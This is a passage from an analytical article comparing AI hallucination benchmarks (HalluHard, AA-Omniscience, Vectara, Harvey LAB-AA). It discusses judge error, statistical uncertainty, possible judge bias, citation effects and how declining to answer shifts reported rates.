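If *a* and *b* are both 10%, a true rate of about 25% appears as 30.2%, and a true rate of about 35% appears as 38.2%. The real gap of 10 points shrinks to 8, but the order stays the same. Errors that affect all models equally make the models look more alike than they are.

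The ranking could change only if the judge treated some models' claims worse than others'. This might happen with search, because GPT-5.2 thinking cites more research papers than Opus, and the judge may miss a supporting passage deep in a long paper.

This could explain part of Opus's lead, but only a very large effect could explain all of it. Opus and GPT-5.2 thinking are 23 points apart in research and almost 20 in medicine. In the human check, the judge's content verdicts were wrong on only about 12% of research claims. To produce the whole gap, the judge would have to be far less accurate on GPT-5.2 thinking's claims, with nearly all the errors counting against that model.

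### How much of the ranking is chance?

Even a perfect judge would leave some uncertainty, because another set of questions or another run would give slightly different rates. For a rate of 30% based on 1,500 independent claims, the standard error, a measure of the typical chance variation, is:

√(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 1,500) ≈ 1.2 percentage points

The 95% range is about twice that in each direction, or plus or minus 2.3 points.

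Claims from the same conversation are related, so the real range is wider, though narrower than plus or minus 9 points. It would be that wide only if all 15 claims in each conversation passed or failed together, which would leave 100 independent results per subject instead of 1,500.

The next table lists six gaps in percentage points and the ratio of each gap to its standard error under both assumptions. A ratio above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. For coding, the calculation uses 600 responses in the independent case and 200 conversations in the extreme case.

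| Comparison | Gap | Standard errors, if claims are independent | Standard errors, if each conversation passes or fails as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 thinking, both with search | 8.0 | 8.3 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.2 thinking and GPT-5.2, without search | 5.0 | 5.1 | 1.7 |
| Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, without search | 1.9 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, without search | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
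| Opus 4.5 in coding, with and without search | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.2 thinking in law, with and without search | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

Opus's lead with search holds even under the extreme assumption, but its 95% range is then wide, from about 2 to 14 points. GPT-5.2's improvement with thinking is probably real too, because claims are unlikely to cluster nearly as strongly as that assumes.

Second, third and fourth place without search are much less clear. The gap between Opus (60.0%) and Gemini 3 Pro (61.9%) barely passes the threshold even if we assume the claims are independent, which they aren't. The gap between GPT-5.2 without thinking (58.8%) and Opus doesn't pass it under either assumption. It is better to treat these three as tied.

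There is also no good evidence, under either assumption, that search harmed Opus in coding or GPT-5.2 thinking in law, the two cases where models seemed to do worse with it.

These calculations treat the two models' results as independent. However, the models start from the same seed questions, and a question that is hard for one will often be hard for the other. Comparing them question by question would usually reduce the uncertainty, but this requires results for each conversation, and the published rates combine them.

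### What the temperature test adds

Fan and colleagues ran Opus 4.5 without search at two temperatures and GLM-4.7 at three. These runs serve as rough repeats of the benchmark.

| Model and temperature | Average | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 at 0 | 60.0 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 |
| Opus 4.5 at 1 | 59.6 | 46.1 | 82.2 | 84.7 | 25.2 |
| GLM-4.7 at 0 | 77.1 | 67.7 | 90.7 | 90.9 | 59.2 |
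| GLM-4.7 at 0.6 | 77.2 | 64.6 | 92.0 | 91.7 | 60.3 |
| GLM-4.7 at 1 | 77.5 | 69.4 | 92.1 | 90.8 | 57.5 |

The averages barely changed. Opus's rate changed by at most 1.8 points in any subject, about what would be expected if claims were independent. GLM-4.7's law rate varied by 4.8 points, more than independent claims would usually produce, so small differences in a single subject are less reliable than differences in the average.

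Running the 150 unused questions in each of law, research and medicine would show fairly directly how much the result depends on the questions chosen. Repeating the test on the same questions can't show this.

### Does an OpenAI judge favor OpenAI models?

GPT-5-mini wrote the research and medical questions, and a version of the same model checks the answers. Language models used as judges can prefer text like their own, so this arrangement could favor OpenAI's models, which take the top two places among models run without search.

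The best argument against a bias toward OpenAI is that the judge compares each claim with a source, which leaves less room for preference than choosing between answers would. Writing the questions doesn't seem to have helped GPT-5-mini much either, since it failed on 92.6% of research claims and 92.7% of medical ones. With search, Anthropic's Opus led by 8 points, and if the judge does favor OpenAI, Opus's real lead is larger.

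This makes strong favoritism unlikely, but a small bias could still account for narrow gaps, such as GPT-5.2's 1.2-point lead over Opus without search. The human checks can't rule out such a bias because Fan and colleagues don't give agreement rates for each developer's models. Having a Claude or Gemini model judge a few hundred of the same claims would be a cheap way to test for it.

### Does asking for citations cause hallucinations?

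A model that has to cite a source for everything may invent sources it would not otherwise have mentioned. The best evidence for this comes from Naboulsi, which tested 12 versions of open-weight models, some of them raw text predictors and others trained further to act as assistants. Each version answered 900 questions on law, science and medicine, with and without a request for at least two citations.

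In the assistant versions, the citation request raised the share of answers with a fabricated or misattributed citation from about 34% to 74%. Longer answers alone don't explain the increase, because when Naboulsi asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources, the share was 28 points lower than with the citation request.

The effect on HalluHard's rates is likely to be smaller. Naboulsi counts answers with at least one bad citation, and the request also led to more citations per answer, which gave each answer more chances to include a bad one. HalluHard's rate is a share of claims, so it doesn't rise just because an answer makes more claims. The models Naboulsi tested were also much weaker than the flagships on the leaderboard and could not search.

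According to HalluHard's website, requiring citations keeps the test focused on ungrounded factual mistakes rather than other qualities of an answer. The judge also needs a named source to compare with the claim, and lawyers, researchers and doctors generally need sources anyway. These reasons seem good enough to justify the design, but the rates may not apply to chats in which nobody asks for citations.

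The wording of the request could also affect the rates and the ranking. HalluHard's law instruction requires precise citations but doesn't include permission to admit uncertainty. When Naboulsi added a sentence stating that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, the share of answers with any citation fell from 67% to 32%. The same sentence might lower HalluHard's rates considerably, and models that respond to it more readily would move up the ranking.

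### Claims without citations

HalluHard doesn't check statements that have no citation. The survey *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related risk, that a model can raise its share of supported statements by leaving out the difficult ones, which makes its answers less informative.

The instruction to cite throughout is the main safeguard. The models also seem to have made many cited claims. In law, for example, Opus 4.5 came close to the maximum of five checked claims per answer.

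However, an answer with five cited claims may still contain uncited ones. The check on claim extraction doesn't rule this out, because the annotators were also looking for cited claims. Fan and colleagues could largely resolve this by reporting how many factual sentences each model left uncited.

### Does the mixed average distort the ranking?

A simple way to see whether the mixed units matter is to leave coding out.

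With search, the averages become 30.6% for Opus 4.5 and 45.7% for GPT-5.2 thinking, so the gap widens but the order stays the same. These figures are probably more relevant to anyone who doesn't use the models for programming.

Without search, the top seven and the bottom four keep their places. The only changes are in the middle, where DeepSeek Reasoner rises from 11th to 8th, GPT-5 without thinking drops from 8th to 10th, and GPT-5-mini from 10th to 11th. The mixed units therefore affect the size of the gaps much more than the ranking.

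### Has anyone repeated the test?

Nobody seems to have independently rerun the full launch table or published a formal critique of the method. The outside evidence on HalluHard's judge therefore comes from studies of other tests. As of June 2026, the paper's public record listed only the original version, which Fan and colleagues submitted on February 1.

A rerun would be useful but might not reproduce the rates exactly, even with the same answers, because the judge depends on live web search and pages move or disappear. During Naboulsi's data collection, a similar judge's searches became less effective, and it began to mark real works as fabricated. Rerunning the old answers alongside any new ones would show whether the judge had changed.

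## Why do other tests give the same models different hallucination rates?

Without search, Gemini 3 Pro has a hallucination rate of 61.9% on HalluHard. Its rate is 90.9% on AA-Omniscience, a test of short factual questions, and 13.6% on a summarization test run by the company Vectara. All three figures can be right because each is a percentage of something different.

### What each test divides by

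HalluHard's average is mostly a share of the cited claims that a model makes. AA-Omniscience comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version as 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A model can answer each question or decline it. The formula is:

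Hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one, so the calculation leaves out correct answers.

Vectara, which sells software that detects and corrects hallucinations, launched the current version of its leaderboard in November 2025. It instructs each model to summarize more than 7,700 articles, one at a time, using only the article and not inferring anything. The articles range from simple news stories to text as dense as a chip manual. Vectara's own detection model scores each summary from 0 to 1, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5.

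The model in Vectara's test doesn't have to recall facts or find sources. If it adds a true fact that isn't in the article it is given, that should still count against it.

The next table shows results from the three tests, in percent. The AA-Omniscience figures are for version 1 and come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page as of early March 2026.

| Model | HalluHard without search, Feb 2026 | HalluHard with search, Feb 2026 | AA-Omniscience v1, Mar 2026 | Vectara, Nov 2025 |
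|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 30.2 | 59.8 with thinking, 75.4 without | – |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, medium effort | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.6 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9 | – | 90.9 | 13.6 |

Vectara's launch article has no figures for Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 because both came out shortly after it was published. It reports rates above 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The near match between 60.0% and 59.8% for Opus is a coincidence.

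### Converting one rate into another

When Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, it answered 53% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. This does not mean that 88% of its answers were false. The rate applies only to the 47% of questions that it didn't get right:

(100% − 53%) × 0.88 ≈ 41% of all questions

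So the model was right on 53% of questions and wrong on 41%, and it declined or was partly right on the other 6%. Artificial Analysis also publishes an index, from −100 to 100, that adds one point for a correct answer and subtracts one for a wrong one. These percentages give an index of about 12. The published score was 13, so the conversion works apart from rounding.

The same arithmetic can change which model looks better. In March 2026, GPT-5.2 at its highest effort setting had a hallucination rate of 80%, lower than Gemini 3 Pro's 91%. But GPT-5.2 gave wrong answers to 45% of all questions, compared with 40% for Gemini 3 Pro.

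The next table adds the share of wrong answers among those graded right or wrong. This measure is closer to HalluHard's method, which evaluates only what a model asserts. The figures are percentages. The Claude models ran AA-Omniscience with thinking on.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | AA-Omniscience rate | Wrong among right and wrong answers | HalluHard without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 26 | 55 | 79.5 |
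| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32 | 32 | 47 | 50 | 65.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46 | 32 | 60 | 42 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56 | 40 | 91 | 42 | 61.9 |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, medium effort | 38 | 38 | 61 | 50 | 53.8 |

AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate ranks the three Claude models in the opposite order from HalluHard. Haiku has by far the lowest rate because it declines or only partly answers about 61% of the questions. When it commits to an answer, it is wrong more than half the time. Counting wrong answers as a share of only the right and wrong ones ranks the Claude models in the same order as HalluHard, including with thinking off. It also puts Opus and Gemini 3 Pro almost level, as HalluHard does.

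The denominator therefore seems to explain most of the disagreement about these four models, but it doesn't explain GPT-5.2's results. That model has the lowest HalluHard average in the table, yet it is wrong on half of the AA-Omniscience questions it attempts, a higher share than Opus or Gemini. GPT-5.2 may stick to safer claims when it can choose what to write about, which a fixed question doesn't allow, but nobody seems to have tested this.

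### What happens when a model declines

All three tests let a model decline to answer without a direct penalty, but declining affects the hallucination rate differently in each. The next table shows this with invented numbers. In each row, a model declines ten more items, first ones it would have got wrong and then ones it would have got right.

| Test and starting results | Rate at the start | After declining 10 it would get wrong | After declining 10 it would get right |
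|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience: 50 right, 40 wrong, 10 declined | 80% | 60% | 67% |
| HalluHard: 100 cited claims, 40 fail | 40% | 33% | 44% |
| Vectara: 100 summaries, 15 fail | 15% | 6% | 17% |

On AA-Omniscience, a model can lower its rate by refusing questions it knows the answer to, because the refusals increase the denominator while the number of mistakes stays the same. In June 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' results page, at 1%. That figure means only that the model almost never guessed wrong on questions it couldn't answer. It doesn't measure how many questions the model could answer.

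The index would fall from 10 to 0 in the last column of the AA-Omniscience row, because the model gives ten fewer correct answers and just as many wrong ones. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis' launch article, presents the index as a way to penalize guessing.

HalluHard usually doesn't count statements that a model withholds, so withholding correct ones raises the model's hallucination rate. Fan and colleagues don't publish an overall figure for how much each model declined to say, but the number of claims they checked in law gives a rough idea.

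Vectara leaves refusals out of its hallucination rate and reports the share of articles each model summarized. Without that second figure, a model could look good by refusing to summarize the hardest articles. Vectara's launch chart of the 25 best models includes only those that summarized at least 95% of the articles.

### The low rates of late 2026

The questions on AA-Omniscience changed in October 2026. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped questions that had become too easy and those from the public set, added new ones, and revised those that were ambiguous or wrong. According to its methodology page, the new version has 3,000 questions, and models answer each one once, without tools. Artificial Analysis warns on its results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, that most models have lower index scores than on version 1 because of the new questions, not because the models got worse.

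At the start of November, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rates on version 1.1, at 4% and 11%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both had 50%.

Argon's 4% depends partly on which questions were asked. A month earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for the same model on version 1. The 15% figure is better for comparing Argon with earlier Gemini models, which were all tested on version 1. The figures below are percentages of all questions.

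| Model, on AA-Omniscience v1 | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.9 | 40.1 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.3 | 22.3 | 22.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 7.5 | 42.5 |

This is a large improvement, because a user would see about a fifth as many wrong answers from Argon as from Gemini 3 Pro. The improvement comes from Argon declining to answer far more often. It also gets slightly fewer questions right.

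HalluHard's errors probably wouldn't fall by as much. "I don't know" is a complete reply to a short question, but HalluHard calls for long answers, in which a model that is confident about the general idea can still attach the wrong detail to a real source. With search, most of Opus 4.5's remaining failures on research questions were of this kind. AA-Omniscience can't detect such failures because the models it tests have no sources to read.

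In March 2026, Haiku 4.5 had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience of any model in Artificial Analysis' data, at 25% without thinking, but the third-highest average rate on HalluHard.

Vectara's results also suggest that these abilities are largely separate. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience but didn't make Vectara's top 25. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, came first on Vectara's test with a 3.3% hallucination rate. On AA-Omniscience, it answered fewer than one in five questions correctly and had a hallucination rate between 66% and 87%, depending on the version and whether thinking was on.

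Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a newer test run by Artificial Analysis, comes closer to HalluHard. Models receive the documents for 120 legal tasks and write memos, deposition summaries and similar work. One language model then lists statements that contradict the documents, attribute to the documents something they don't contain, or have no basis in them. A second model looks for reasons to reject each finding. One serious hallucination reduces the score for the whole task to zero. But the check does not cover citations to cases and statutes, which are what HalluHard checks in law.

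### Which figure to use

Someone who wants cited research should start with HalluHard's research rates with search (29.6% for Opus 4.5 and 52.6% for GPT-5.2 thinking) rather than its averages. A low AA-Omniscience rate is not a substitute for these figures. Both models now have successors, so the figures are more useful for judging how much checking cited answers need than for choosing between current models.

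For document summaries, Vectara's test is the closest match, as long as the reader also looks at the answer rate. Vectara's detector flagged unsupported content in 13.6% of Gemini 3 Pro's summaries, or about one in seven. Rates were higher for long and technical articles, so a person who summarizes contracts should expect a higher rate than the average. The launch figures are also a year old, and the models named above all have successors. For legal files, Harvey LAB-AA is probably more relevant because it tests finished work based on many documents.

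AA-Omniscience fits best for short factual questions without search, but its hallucination rate alone is a poor basis for choosing a model. Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, had the highest accuracy on version 1.1, at 68%. Its index of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, or roughly two-thirds of those it didn't get right.

Gemini 4 Carbon gets 58 of every 100 questions right and about 5 wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 has an index of 48 and a rate of 50%, which together imply about 65 right and 17 wrong. Opus therefore gives about 7 more correct answers and 13 more wrong ones. Carbon is the better choice if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 0.6 times the benefit of a correct one. That is surely the case for medical or legal facts that nobody will check. Opus would be better for a pub quiz where wrong guesses aren't penalized. In late October, though,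 Google was offering Carbon only to selected users.

These differences should matter less for easy questions when models can search, since models with search were already near the maximum score on SimpleQA before HalluHard came out. But knowledge still helps a model search for the right thing. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting AI models to other software. A model that takes MCP to mean "Multi Client Persistence" will look up the wrong subject.
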